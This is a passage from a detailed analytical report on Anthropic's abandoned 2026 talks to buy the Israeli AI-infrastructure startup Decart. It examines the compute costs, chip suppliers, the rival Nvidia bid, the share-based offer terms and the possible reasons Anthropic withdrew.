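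Unlike the public, Anthropic's managers in August could see the computing bills as they came in and knew which contracts they were about to sign. But even they did not have the quarter's final results, because the quarter ended three weeks after Anthropic had backed out. The November figures are good evidence of the conditions in which Anthropic considered Decart, but not of what it expected Decart to save.

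Several things suggest that Anthropic was short of chips in mid-2026, not just worried about their price. *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (Wang, 2026) described the company's chip project on 6 August as a response to a shortage of processors. Nvidia told investors later that month that supply would stay tight into 2027. Anthropic says in its S-1 that it buys short-term capacity "during periods of high demand", which implies that its long-term capacity had not been enough. None of this shows how much the shortage affected Claude's users. Bloomberg's source talked about absorbing more demand but did not say that Anthropic was turning any away.

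Anthropic was lowering prices rather than raising them, so a lower cost for each answer became more valuable as a way to protect its margin. The day before Bloomberg's story, Anthropic cancelled a planned 50% price rise for its Sonnet 5 model, according to a headline listed beneath 许's article. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models, together with contractual discounts, reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

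### One model on several makes of chip

Anthropic depends less on a single make of chip than many AI companies do. In the spring of 2026 it said it trained and ran Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so it could run each job on the chip that suited it best. By the time of the S-1, it had added GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's main rival.

The filing also describes a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which work runs on which chips across cloud providers. Anthropic says the layer took years of heavy investment to build, keeps costs down and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier.

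DOS would have worked one level below the orchestration layer. That layer chooses a chip for each job, and DOS affects how fast the job runs on it. Better kernels can therefore change which chip is the best choice. Suppose an hour on one chip costs $2 and produces 100 units of work, while an hour on another costs $1 and produces 45. The first is the better value, at 50 units per dollar against 45. If better kernels raise the second chip's output by a fifth, it produces 54 units per dollar and becomes the better value. Anthropic could then move work to it, and would be in a stronger position the next time it negotiated with the first supplier.

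Keeping Claude fast takes more work with each kind of chip Anthropic uses, since engineers have to retune the kernels for each make and each new generation. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon alone covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4. Few startups besides Decart could offer experience with all three makes of chip that Anthropic used most.

The fit was incomplete because Decart does not list AMD's chips among those DOS supports, and AMD was becoming important to Anthropic at the time. Wallstreetcn headlines from July, also listed beneath 许's article, report an AMD chip order worth tens of billions of dollars and a $5 billion investment by AMD in Anthropic.

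### Amazon as investor and supplier

Amazon, Anthropic's closest chip supplier, is also one of its largest investors. Earlier in 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain commercial milestones. It had already invested $8 billion, so the total could reach $33 billion. In the same agreement Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years and secured up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity. Project Rainier, a cluster that Amazon built with Anthropic to train and run Claude, already had nearly half a million Trainium2 chips in use.

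Google and Microsoft are in a similar position. According to Forlini, all three have invested in Anthropic, sell it computing capacity, buy its models and compete with it. In its S-1, Anthropic calls these relationships "multifaceted and complex" and warns investors that the suppliers could put their own computing needs first and could use what they learn about its business against it.

Anthropic's purchase of Decart would have had advantages and drawbacks for Amazon. As a shareholder, Amazon gains when Claude becomes cheaper to run. Anthropic had already promised Amazon the $100 billion, which limited the risk to Amazon's chip sales if Claude needed fewer chips for the same work. A faster Claude on Trainium would also have been a good advertisement for the chip. But Decart, a Trainium specialist that Amazon had featured in its marketing, would have belonged to a customer that also buys from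 Google and Nvidia. Decart's work on those companies' chips would have made it easier for Anthropic to spend any money beyond the $100 billion elsewhere.

Owning the software would have reduced one of the risks in Anthropic's S-1. A company that relies on its suppliers to make their chips run fast has to tell them a lot about its models, and it gets improvements only when they choose to make them. With its own specialists for every make of chip, Anthropic would have needed less help from suppliers.

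### What Anthropic's own engineers already do

Anthropic had already begun this work without Decart. Amazon says Anthropic's engineers are in touch almost daily with those at Annapurna Labs, on everything from "low-level optimization work" to the architecture of future chips. Annapurna uses feedback from Anthropic's training runs in designing the next generation of Trainium. Decart's engineers had also worked with Annapurna well before the talks.

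Anthropic also said in the S-1 amendment that the costly short-term capacity had "partially offset" its "underlying compute efficiency improvements" in the third quarter. So by its own account it was already getting more out of its computing while it negotiated with Decart, although it did not say how much more or how.

According to a Wallstreetcn headline of 24 July, listed among the related articles under 许's report, Anthropic used Claude to adapt its software to AMD's chips in a single weekend. If that is right, it weakens part of the case for buying Decart, whose selling point was that DOS shortens such a move from months to weeks. But the headline does not show how well the adapted code performed.

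With engineers this experienced, Anthropic could probably expect only a modest gain from DOS, but even 1% of its third-quarter computing bill was nearly $100 million.

Decart licensed DOS to AI labs, so Anthropic could have asked for a licence, and a modest gain does not explain why it wanted to buy the company. Bloomberg's sources did not say why it preferred a purchase, but there are some likely reasons. Engineers who tune kernels for a model have to know its design in detail, and Anthropic has good reason to keep Claude's design from a supplier that also works for competitors. A purchase would also have kept competitors from using DOS and any later improvements to it. Finally, it would have brought in a team of specialists at once. People who can program several makes of chip at the lowest level are scarce, and one of Bloomberg's sources had singled out the quality of Decart's infrastructure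 engineers.

### Was it a bet on "efficiency rather than scale"?

Dina described the deal as a bet on efficiency rather than scale, arguing that cheap Chinese models were undercutting Western AI companies and that investors had grown wary of enormous computing bills. On this view, Anthropic would spend $6 billion on a company whose purpose was to get more work out of each chip because it was about to show its accounts to the stock market. Dina thought the timing, so close to a listing, was probably not a coincidence.

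Anthropic's other contracts do not fit the second half of that description. Apart from Curry's examples, the press had reported several more by the end of August. They include two in 卜, in *Anthropic加码自研AI芯片*, another Wallstreetcn article, and one from Forkast, a news site that covers technology and finance:

| Supplier | Reported size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Colossus 1 data centre) | $1.25 billion a month | Curry |
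| Nscale (cloud computing) | $45 billion | 卜 |
| Google (AI chips) | $36 billion | 卜 |
| TeraWulf (bitcoin miner) | $19 billion | Curry |
| Volta Infra (data centre in Norway) | $10 billion over six years | Forkast |
| Riot Platforms (bitcoin miner) | $9.1 billion over 20 years | Curry |

The five contracts with a stated total come to about $119 billion, or 20 times Decart's $6 billion price. That sum would have paid for less than five months at Colossus 1. Anthropic kept signing contracts after the talks ended. Its agreements with SpaceX, made between May and October, give it access to as much as $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. Anthropic was plainly relying on scale, and Decart would have been a small addition.

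Anthropic's large investment in computing also made efficiency valuable. A program that makes every chip 10% more productive is worth ten times as much to a company with a million chips as to one with a hundred thousand. Curry came closer to this point when suggesting that Decart's technology could help Anthropic get more out of the computing it had already bought.

Dina also described Anthropic as spending heavily in order to spend less. Most of Anthropic's contracts would have prevented it from cutting its spending, at least for some years. If a company has committed to pay for a fixed amount of capacity, faster software does not lower the bill. It lets the same capacity do more work, which earns or saves money only if customers want the extra work or it replaces something the company can stop paying for. Bloomberg's source more accurately described the benefit as room for more demand.

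The case for Decart depended on continued growth. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic is bound by its computing contracts while its customers can leave at any time. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recover the spending, and raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is close to saturation. If demand leveled off, more efficient software would leave Anthropic with more idle chips that it still had to pay for. It could cancel some short-term capacity and use the rest for research, but the software would be worth much less than during a chip shortage.

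### Other routes to cheaper computing

Buying Decart was one of several ways Anthropic was trying to cut its computing costs in the summer of 2026. The most ambitious was to develop its own chip. On 2 July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* that the company was discussing a partnership with Samsung. The project was at an early stage, and Anthropic had not committed to a design.

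On 5 August, a month later and a week before the news about Decart, Anthropic confirmed that it was setting up a chip team. It said it was hiring engineers to design chips and models together so that Claude would run faster and more efficiently, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic builds custom AI chip team amid hardware shortages*. 卜's *Anthropic确认组建自研AI芯片团队，采用“多芯片”策略支撑Claude扩张* adds that the company would keep using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. A job advertisement offered $320,000 to $485,000 a year to people who had already taken a chip to mass production and could make major decisions without a large organisation behind them. Anthropic had hired Clive Chan, who had worked on OpenAI's first chip, in June, and it hired Amir Salek, a veteran of Google's chip programme, in late August.

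On 27 August, Reuters reported that Anthropic had also discussed buying MatX, a chip designer founded by former Google TPU engineers, for roughly $7 billion. Two people briefed on the matter described the talks, and a third said they had turned into partnership discussions (Cherney and Hu, 2026, *Exclusive-Anthropic planned, then abandoned $7 billion purchase of MatX, sources say*). Reuters could not find out why the purchase had fallen through. In the preceding weeks, Anthropic had also met a range of other chip startups to learn about their designs.

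The MatX talks show that Anthropic was willing to consider a price like Decart's for technical expertise, but also to walk away. Reuters did not date the talks, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was considering both purchases at once. The two companies would have met different needs. The MatX talks suggested an interest in a training chip, according to Cherney and Hu, whereas Decart's staff would reportedly have worked on inference.

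A third route was Anthropic Direct, a programme for leasing dedicated data-centre capacity long-term from outside partners, who find the sites and power and run the buildings. Anthropic expects this to replace the expensive short-term capacity as the new sites open. It began signing the contracts around 30 September, after the Decart talks had ended. The leases run for five years, and the rent totals $125.2 billion.

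Chips and data centres both take time to build. 卜 puts the cost of designing one generation of chips at several hundred million dollars, and the time from design to usable hardware at more than a year. Decart's software already existed, and if it worked as well for Claude as Decart promised, it could have produced savings within months. Decart's engineers might also have helped with later chip projects, because a new chip needs a compiler and fast kernels before anyone can use it.

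## What was offered, and what part did Nvidia play?

Neither Anthropic nor Decart confirmed the talks, so the only public accounts of the offer are half a dozen press reports published within a week in August. The Israeli papers Globes and Calcalist, along with Bloomberg, published the first stories. Reuters then reported the talks too, according to Calcalist's *Anthropic in talks to acquire Israeli AI startup Decart for $6 billion*. On 16 August, Calcalist's *Anthropic closes in on $7 billion Decart deal after beating Nvidia* and Globes' *Anthropic acquisition to make Decart founders billionaires* (2026) gave details of the payment.

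### The August reports

| Date | Outlet | Kind of source | Price | State of the talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Globes | Unnamed, partly "market sources" | About $5 billion | Negotiations under way, outcome uncertain |
| 10 August | Calcalist | Unnamed | $6–7 billion | Advanced drafts, signing possible within a week |
| 12 August | Bloomberg (Doan and colleagues) | "People familiar with the matter" | About $6 billion | Not final, could fall through |
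| By 13 August | Reuters, as relayed by Calcalist | Unclear | About $6 billion | In talks |
| 16 August | Calcalist | Unnamed, some close to the deal | About $7 billion, mostly in shares | Exchanging advanced drafts |
| 16 August | Globes | Unnamed, partly "industry estimates" | At most $6 billion, mostly in shares | Final stages |

On 10 August neither Israeli paper named Anthropic as the buyer. Calcalist wrote only that another giant company had come in when Decart was close to an agreement with Nvidia. Three days later Calcalist presented Bloomberg's story as confirmation of its own. Bloomberg did confirm that Decart was discussing a sale at about that price, but Calcalist had thought SpaceX was the most likely buyer.

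*Илон Маск назвал "фейком" сообщение о возможной покупке израильского стартапа Decart* (2026), from the Russian-language Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, reported on 11 August that sources close to Decart denied any talks about a sale. Bloomberg's story the next day makes that hard to believe. The market sources who spoke to Globes doubted that anyone really intended to buy Decart, since its sales were low and it had changed its product focus. They also thought its engineers would attract a buyer more than its products would, and that view held up better than their doubts about a buyer's intentions.

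It is unclear whether Reuters had its own source. Calcalist credits Reuters with the details about Decart's team joining the inference organisation and about absorbing more demand, but Bloomberg's sources gave the same details. Calcalist also credits Bloomberg with describing the talks as "at an early stage", but those words do not appear in Fortune's copy of the Bloomberg story. They may come from an earlier version, which would also explain why The Jerusalem Post described the talks that way.

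The expected signing date moved back during the week. By 16 August, Calcalist expected a signature within about a month, before Anthropic's IPO, instead of within days, though it rated the chances of a deal by early September as high. The Hebrew version, *לקראת חתימת הסכם* (חזני and שולמן, 2026), gives the same timetable. Calcalist also reported that Decart had hired Catalyst, a small investment bank, to advise on the sale.

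Of the reported prices, $6 billion has the best support. Bloomberg and Globes both reported it, and Globes described it as Anthropic's upper limit. Calcalist's $7 billion appears in both language versions of its story, but the English one calls it "roughly 50%" more than the $4 billion valuation in May, when it is 75% more. Three days earlier, Calcalist's *Why Anthropic is willing to pay $6 billion for Decart* had made the same comparison with $6 billion, for which 50% is correct, so the paper probably changed the price but not the percentage. The $6 billion and $7 billion figures could also both be accurate but measure different things. Buyers often set aside extra shares to keep a startup's employees, and some sources count these in the price while others don't.

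### SpaceX and Musk's denial

Calcalist's first headline described "Musk's SpaceX circling" Decart, but the article reported only that several people in the industry had speculated that SpaceX was the new bidder, and that by unspecified estimates Amazon and the cloud company Nebius were interested too. The next morning, וייזברג (2026) pointed out in the rival Globes that the headline named only Musk (*אילון מאסק מכחיש את הדיווח בכלכליסט*).

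The speculation was based on some real connections. Musk had written "wow" on X after trying Oasis in 2024, and Calcalist reported that he and Dean Leitersdorf had stayed in regular contact since then. Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia who had backed Decart from its first funding round, is considered close to Musk. SpaceX had also just acquired the AI startup Cursor for $60 billion. These facts make an interest in Decart plausible, but they are not evidence of a bid.

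On 11 August, Musk replied "fake news" to a user's question on X. According to NEWSru.co.il, the user then deleted the question, so readers can no longer check exactly which claim Musk was denying. By then, the story had become more definite as it was repeated. NEWSru.co.il wrote that Israeli media had reported that SpaceX was discussing a purchase for $6 billion to $7 billion that could close that week. Doan and colleagues also wrote that Calcalist had reported talks between Decart and SpaceX.

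On 13 August Calcalist reported the denial but added that sources involved in Decart's negotiations had insisted SpaceX was among the interested parties. Their account is better evidence than the industry speculation in the first article, but they had a motive to talk up the competition, because every additional bidder strengthened Decart's position. On 16 August Calcalist stated as fact that SpaceX had considered buying Decart earlier and might return. Musk's two-word denial does not rule out that SpaceX had looked at the company earlier. But Anthropic was the bidder that displaced Nvidia, and no outlet reported an offer, a price or a draft contract from SpaceX.

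### Would it have been Anthropic's largest acquisition?

Bloomberg called the deal Anthropic's "largest known acquisition", and the company's earlier purchases support this. The first was Bun, which makes tools for JavaScript programmers. Anthropic announced the purchase on 2 December 2025 without giving a price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic makes first acquisition with purchase of Bun to accelerate Claude Code* (2025). A person with knowledge of the deal had told The Information, a technology news site, that the companies were discussing a price in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

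Anthropic then bought Vercept, which automates computer tasks, and in April 2026 Coefficient Bio, which SiliconANGLE (2026) counted as its third purchase in six months. Coefficient Bio's price, about $400 million according to Muppidi in *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million*, is the highest reported for any of these purchases. A later target was Stainless, whose software helps developers and AI agents connect to AI models and whose customers included OpenAI and Google. The Information reported advanced talks at a price of at least $300 million, and PrivSource, a database of company deals, lists the purchase as completed.

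The reported price of Stainless, $300 million, was a minimum, so it may have cost more than Coefficient Bio, but it would have had to cost 20 times that minimum to match Decart. The reported prices of Bun, Coefficient Bio and Stainless add up to roughly $1 billion. Vercept's price is missing, but it is very unlikely to change the ranking. The press has reported only one other plan similar in size to the Decart deal, the abandoned purchase of MatX.

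### Did Nvidia offer less than Anthropic, or more?

Nvidia, a shareholder since May, was the first company seriously interested in buying Decart, according to Calcalist. Globes believed that one of the offers of around $5 billion came from Nvidia. The newspaper compared the possible purchase with two that Nvidia had made two years earlier, of Run:ai and Deci AI, which were also Israeli companies with technology for using AI hardware more efficiently.

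Calcalist has given two accounts of how Nvidia lost. On 10 August it wrote that Nvidia's talks with Decart "collapsed after higher offers emerged", and it repeated this on 13 August. On 16 August it wrote that Nvidia had probably offered more than Anthropic, but that the founders and Sequoia preferred Anthropic. Globes reported that evening that Nvidia had offered an estimated $7 billion to $8 billion and Anthropic at most $6 billion.

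In the first account, Anthropic outbid Nvidia, a chip maker that already owned shares in Decart, because it valued the startup more highly, and the sellers took the highest offer. In the second, the sellers turned down an extra $1 billion to $2 billion from another buyer because they wanted something else that Anthropic could give them.

The two accounts could both be true if Nvidia bid twice, though no outlet described a second bid. Nvidia might have offered around $5 billion, been outbid by Anthropic at $6 billion, and then offered $7 billion to $8 billion after the sellers had decided. This fits all the reported numbers. But Calcalist wrote that Decart halted the negotiations with Nvidia once it had Anthropic's offer, so Nvidia would have had to raise its bid without negotiations under way.

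People may also have been valuing the same offer differently. Anthropic was offering shares, and a source who expected them to double in value at the IPO could honestly have called $6 billion of them a higher offer than $7 billion in cash. Or the first report may have been slightly wrong. NEWSru.co.il's headline for its summary of Calcalist's story said Decart had refused Nvidia for a "larger investor", which does not necessarily mean a larger bid.

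The later account is more likely to be right about the final offers. Globes and Calcalist both published it, and since they disagreed about Anthropic's price, Globes probably wasn't just copying Calcalist, though their sources may have overlapped. The sellers also had reason to like this version in August, because it let them say that they had a richer offer and had chosen Anthropic on its merits. By September it no longer made them look good, yet *בחרו באנתרופיק* (גלעד, 2026), a Globes analysis published after Anthropic had withdrawn, still described the founders as choosing Anthropic over Nvidia.

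Calcalist's explanation for Nvidia's higher price is less convincing. Calcalist wrote that Nvidia could offer more partly because it was already an investor. An investor that buys the whole company gets back the part of the price that goes to its own shares. But the investors in May's $300 million round together bought only about 7.5% of Decart, at a valuation of $4 billion, and Nvidia was one of at least ten. Even the full 7.5% would have returned less than $600 million of a $7.5 billion price. If Nvidia offered $1 billion to $2 billion more than Anthropic, it must have done so mostly because it thought Decart was worth more, or because it badly wanted to keep the company from someone else.

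### Why take shares instead of a higher price?

According to Globes, Anthropic would have paid a few hundred million dollars in cash and the rest in its own shares. Decart's shareholders expected those shares to earn them more than Nvidia's higher offer. People in the market were discussing a valuation of $2 trillion for Anthropic's IPO, about twice its recent valuation by private investors, according to Calcalist.

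Anthropic had paid this way before. Particle News' *anthropic reportedly buys coefficient bio in 400 million all stock deal*, which relays reporting by the newsletter Newcomer, says the sellers of Coefficient Bio received only shares. Anthropic's most recent valuation was $380 billion at the time and $965 billion by August. If the sellers received their shares at the earlier valuation, their $400 million had grown to about $1 billion in four months, or somewhat less after allowing for shares Anthropic had issued since.

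For Decart, suppose that Anthropic paid $300 million in cash and $5.7 billion in shares, and that Nvidia offered $7.5 billion entirely in cash. (No outlet reported how Nvidia meant to pay.) The value of Anthropic's offer then depends on two numbers: the valuation at which the contract prices the shares, and Anthropic's valuation on the day the sellers can sell them. Leaving out taxes and any new shares, the package would be worth:

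| Anthropic's valuation when the sellers can sell | Contract prices the shares at a $1 trillion valuation | Contract prices the shares at a $2 trillion valuation |
|---|---|---|
| $0.7 trillion | $4.3 billion | $2.3 billion |
| $1 trillion | $6.0 billion | $3.2 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $8.9 billion | $4.6 billion |
| $2 trillion | $11.7 billion | $6.0 billion |

If the deal priced the shares at a $1 trillion valuation, the sellers would do better than with Nvidia once Anthropic was worth more than about $1.26 trillion. At the $2 trillion people expected, they would be more than $4 billion ahead. If the deal priced the shares at $2 trillion, the sellers would get none of the expected gain, and Anthropic would have to be worth more than $2.5 trillion for them to beat Nvidia's cash. None of the August reports gives the contract price, but the sellers' choice makes much more sense if it was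 near the private valuation.

The three founders had the most to gain or lose because together they still owned about 64% of Decart, according to industry estimates in Globes. Their share of a $6 billion sale would be worth about $3.8 billion, compared with $4.8 billion from Nvidia in the example, so they would give up $1 billion on paper for the chance of a larger gain.

Besides the uncertain share price, Decart's shareholders risked a long wait before they could sell. Until the IPO there would be no public market for the shares. Companies that go public also normally forbid existing shareholders to sell for a period, often six months, so the price half a year after the IPO would matter more to Decart's owners than the price on the first day of trading. Calcalist expected the offering in September, although it also cited a Wall Street Journal report that allowed for October. Anthropic did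 not publish its S-1 until 26 October. With a six-month restriction, Decart's shareholders could not have sold before the spring of 2027. Calcalist suggested that the purchase of Decart was contributing to the delay in publishing the S-1, which would also have pushed back the date when Decart's shareholders could sell.

Tax made waiting to sell the shares riskier. Globes estimated that the Israeli state could collect up to NIS 4.2 billion from the three founders, or about $1.4 billion at the exchange rate implied by its other figures. If the founders received 64% of $300 million in cash, they would have less than $200 million to pay it with. Racheli Guz-Lavi, a tax lawyer, told Globes that Israeli law lets sellers postpone the tax until they sell the shares if the deal meets certain conditions. Without that postponement, the founders could have owed several times their cash proceeds in tax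 on shares they could not yet sell.

According to Calcalist, the founders and Sequoia considered more than money. They believed Anthropic was the best company to take Decart into its next stage, and they liked that it had no development centre in Israel. Decart would have become that centre, whereas at Nvidia it would have joined several Israeli companies that Nvidia had already bought. Nvidia would probably also have had little interest in letting Decart's engineers continue to make Amazon's and Google's chips faster, and Decart claimed its largest gains on those chips.

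The sellers stopped negotiating with Nvidia before they had a signed contract with Anthropic. When Anthropic withdrew, Gilad called this a gamble that had failed at the last minute, and warned that Decart might struggle to find another buyer after turning Nvidia down.

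## Why did Anthropic walk away?

Neither company has publicly said why the talks ended. The public account comes from Bloomberg's report of 7 September, which relied on people familiar with the matter. They asked for anonymity because the discussions were private, according to Ynet's *Anthropic walks away from $6 billion deal*. They said Anthropic completed due diligence and then decided against buying Decart. One said the companies could still find other ways to work together. Both companies declined to comment.

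Most other outlets only repeated this account. Reuters said in its dispatch in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, that it could not verify the story. *Anthropic hoppar av miljardaffären med startup* (Colliander, 2026) gave the same account in Swedish and linked to Bloomberg's article. Globes' *Due diligence and move to US derailed Decart acquisition* added that the companies had signed a letter of intent, which sets out the terms of a planned deal, and that Anthropic could leave without paying a penalty because there was no binding contract yet.

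Globes also said Bloomberg had speculated about several reasons for the withdrawal, including disappointment with the technology. Ynet, Reuters and The Next Web's *Anthropic has walked away from its $6bn Decart deal, Bloomberg reports* summarised the same Bloomberg story without mentioning any of these reasons. The Next Web added that the reporting did not establish whether Anthropic objected to the price or to something it found in due diligence. The reasons in Globes are therefore probably its own guesses.

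Four explanations have circulated: a problem with Decart's technology or business, a dispute over moving its staff to the United States, the approaching IPO, and Anthropic's conclusion that it could get the same gains without buying the company.

### Did due diligence turn up a problem?

Calcalist's *What made Anthropic walk away from the $6 billion Decart deal?* assumed that Anthropic had suddenly discovered something it disliked. It asked whether Decart's software, which is supposed to work on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, had performed less well than expected, or whether the gains had shrunk at very large scale. It cited nobody who had seen test results.

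These questions have some force because Anthropic withdrew just when it had learned the most about Decart. The doubt about scale was also natural, since Decart had 100 people and had never published a result for a large training run.

No outlet has described the tests Anthropic ran. A buyer of optimisation software usually learns most by running its own models on it, because the seller chose the models in the advertised benchmarks. A buyer that wants to keep a model secret can test a stand-in with the same dimensions but random parameters, since the speed of most operations depends on the size of the arrays, not the values in them. This would not work for every part of DOS, because the calculations that Decart's sparse attention can skip depend on real parameters and real data.

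The buyer then has to compare the result with its own tuned kernels, not with the free software a smaller customer might use. Suppose the seller's kernels double the speed of operations that take up 30% of the running time and match the buyer's on the rest. A job that took 100 seconds would take 85, so the whole program would run only 1.18 times as fast.

Scale can reduce the gain further. In a training run, chips spend part of each step calculating and part waiting for data from other chips. If a step has 80 milliseconds of calculation and 20 of waiting, software that doubles the speed of calculation cuts the step from 100 milliseconds to 60, making it 1.67 times as fast. On a much larger cluster, the waiting might take 80 milliseconds. The same software would then cut the step from 160 milliseconds to 120, making it only 1.33 times as fast. The answer to Calcalist's question about scale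 could therefore be an effect like this one rather than a defect in DOS.

A careful buyer would also check the quality of the faster model's answers. It could then ask the seller to adapt an unfamiliar model to a new chip. The number of hours the seller's engineers spent on this would show how much of the product is automatic.

The remaining checks cover who owns the code and whether the engineers who wrote it will stay. A buyer's lawyers look for evidence that every contributor has signed over the rights, that the company has complied with the licences of any open-source components, and that no customer or partner has a claim on the code. Decart developed software alongside Amazon's engineers, so its contracts with Amazon would be an obvious place to look. The buyer also needs to know which engineers wrote the essential parts and what would persuade them to stay. Buyers often make part of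 the payment depend on those engineers working for several more years.

If Anthropic did run such tests, a modest result would be unsurprising, because its own engineers had already tuned Claude for the same chips. A serious fault is much less likely, because a buyer that had found the software broken would have had little reason to keep discussing cooperation. Calcalist's report, *Anthropic drops plans to acquire Israeli AI startup Decart*, also said the willingness to work together suggested that Anthropic had not necessarily rejected the technology.

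Amazon's later decision to buy DOS is further evidence that DOS had no serious fault. Amazon knew the software well from its earlier work with Decart (Bishop, 2026, *Why Amazon might pay billions for Decart*). But Amazon could value DOS highly even if Anthropic had measured only a small gain. According to *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium* (Peddie, 2026), Amazon plans to sell Trainium outside its own data centres and needs software that makes the chip easy to use. Most of those customers will not have engineers like Anthropic's, so DOS has more to offer them than it had to offer Anthropic.

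i24NEWS reported that Nvidia declined to reopen its talks with Decart after Anthropic left, but that decision is harder to interpret. Nvidia may have taken Anthropic's withdrawal as a warning, as Calcalist had predicted other buyers would. It may also have been busy with its $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, which it had announced the week before. Decart had also turned Nvidia down once already.

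The doubts about Decart's business are better supported than the doubts about its technology, but they do not explain why Anthropic withdrew when it did. Calcalist put Decart's annual revenue at several tens of millions of dollars. The company had moved between products, earned much of its income from individual projects, and had no settled business model. Globes suggested that the business may have been too small for Anthropic. But Anthropic could have learned all this before it signed a letter of intent, and Decart's sales to others mattered little because Anthropic wanted the software and engineers for its own use. Calcalist also thought a financial surprise was unlikely at such a young and small company.

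Calcalist also speculated about Dean Leitersdorf's commitment. Leitersdorf was 27 and had said from the beginning that Decart should become a company on the scale of Google or Meta. The paper suggested that Anthropic may have concluded he was more attracted by Anthropic's shares than by the work of building Decart inside another company. But a buyer that mainly wants engineers does have to worry about whether they will stay, and that worry is closely related to the only explanation for which any newspaper claimed to have sources.

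### Tel Aviv or San Francisco

Globes reported that Anthropic's main demand was for Decart to move its centre of operations from Tel Aviv to San Francisco, and that the three founders refused. Decart's roughly 100 employees were to move under individual agreements, and Anthropic may also have wanted to transfer the intellectual property. Globes attributed its account of the dispute to "sources close to Decart", who were convinced that Anthropic had been enthusiastic about the technology.

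On this account, the two sides disagree about who ended the talks. If Anthropic insisted on the move and the founders refused, Anthropic could say it had walked away, and Decart could say it had turned down a condition. Globes therefore doubted that Anthropic had withdrawn by choice.

A dispute over location would explain why the talks broke down late, since parties often leave employment terms until the price and the technology look settled. The founders owned most of Decart, and Anthropic wanted their skills as much as their software, so no deal was possible without them. A disagreement about where people live would also leave room for a licence or other cooperation. Anthropic had a practical reason to ask them to move, because engineers who tune kernels for Claude would have to work closely with the people who design it, most of whom are in San Francisco.

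However, the sources had an interest in this version. After a failed sale, Decart needed new buyers to believe that Anthropic had liked what it saw. Saying that Anthropic loved the technology but Decart wanted to stay in Israel is about the best explanation a startup could give. Globes' headline presents the demand as an established cause of the collapse, but the article bases this on what one side believes.

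The account also conflicts with Calcalist's report three weeks earlier, in August, that the founders preferred Anthropic partly because Decart would become its development centre in Israel. Calcalist's September analysis still said the lost deal would have brought such a centre to the country. Perhaps the founders had hoped for this and Anthropic had never agreed to it. A letter of intent can easily leave such a point open, so the two sides may have discovered their disagreement only when they negotiated the details. If Anthropic did promise a centre in Tel Aviv, it must have changed its mind, and Globes gives no reason for the change.

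The Hebrew edition of Globes was more cautious. In an analysis the next morning, Gilad listed the move to San Francisco and Anthropic's strategy before its IPO among many possible reasons that people in the industry were discussing.

### The approaching IPO

Anthropic was close to holding the largest share sale in history when it withdrew from the talks. Reuters expected the company to begin marketing the shares in mid-October at the earliest and to list them before the US midterm elections in early November.

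According to AllMind, a company has to publish its S-1 at least 15 days before its road show, the presentations where it markets its shares to investors. For a road show in mid-October, Anthropic would have had to publish by about 1 October. A contract signed in mid-September would have reached Anthropic's lawyers and accountants in the last two weeks of preparation.

The S-1 came out on 26 October. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the sale raised $81.3 billion and that the share price rose when trading began.

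The Next Web made the best argument that the IPO mattered. Anthropic wanted to show investors both low costs and disciplined acquisitions. Buying Decart would have helped with costs but made Anthropic look less disciplined, because paying a large premium for a startup a few weeks before a listing is hard to defend to new shareholders. Calcalist noted that even Elon Musk, who seldom follows convention, waited until SpaceX's IPO was complete before buying the AI company Cursor.

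Dilution is a weak part of the argument. When a company issues new shares, each existing share represents a smaller part of it. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, after putting in $65 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). At that valuation, paying for Decart with $5.7 billion in shares would have increased the number of Anthropic shares by about 0.6%. The IPO increased it by between 4% and 5%. Anthropic proposed to issue 801 million new shares in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the final price implies a total of about 18 billion.

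New shares would not have weakened the founders' control either, because the S-1 gives them a special class of stock with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, however many ordinary shares there are. Anthropic could have avoided dilution altogether by paying cash, but the sellers wanted shares. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put its cash on hand at $131 billion (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), and Decart would have cost less than 5% of that.

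The expected rise in the share price was a greater obstacle. If Anthropic had issued the $5.7 billion in shares at its May valuation, they would have been worth roughly $8.5 billion at the IPO price, after allowing for the new shares in the offering. The more confident Anthropic was about its IPO, the more expensive it was to pay with shares at the old price. The sellers would have resisted a higher price, because they preferred Anthropic to Nvidia for the expected gain. No outlet has reported a dispute about this, but both sides would have known what the shares were worth if they had waited a few months.

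Globes gave a different account, in which Anthropic worried about a fall in its share price and shareholders may have sold when a lock-up period began. This account is confused, because a lock-up prevents shareholders from selling and Anthropic had no listed shares in September. Globes also suggested, more plausibly, that both sides may have wanted to see how the market received Anthropic before they considered the deal again.

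### What would Anthropic have had to disclose?

An S-1 must disclose anything a reasonable investor would consider important when deciding whether to buy the shares. Anthropic would very probably have had to include a signed $6 billion purchase, with the price, the number of shares issued and the main risks. That would have taken its lawyers some work but would hardly have threatened the timetable.

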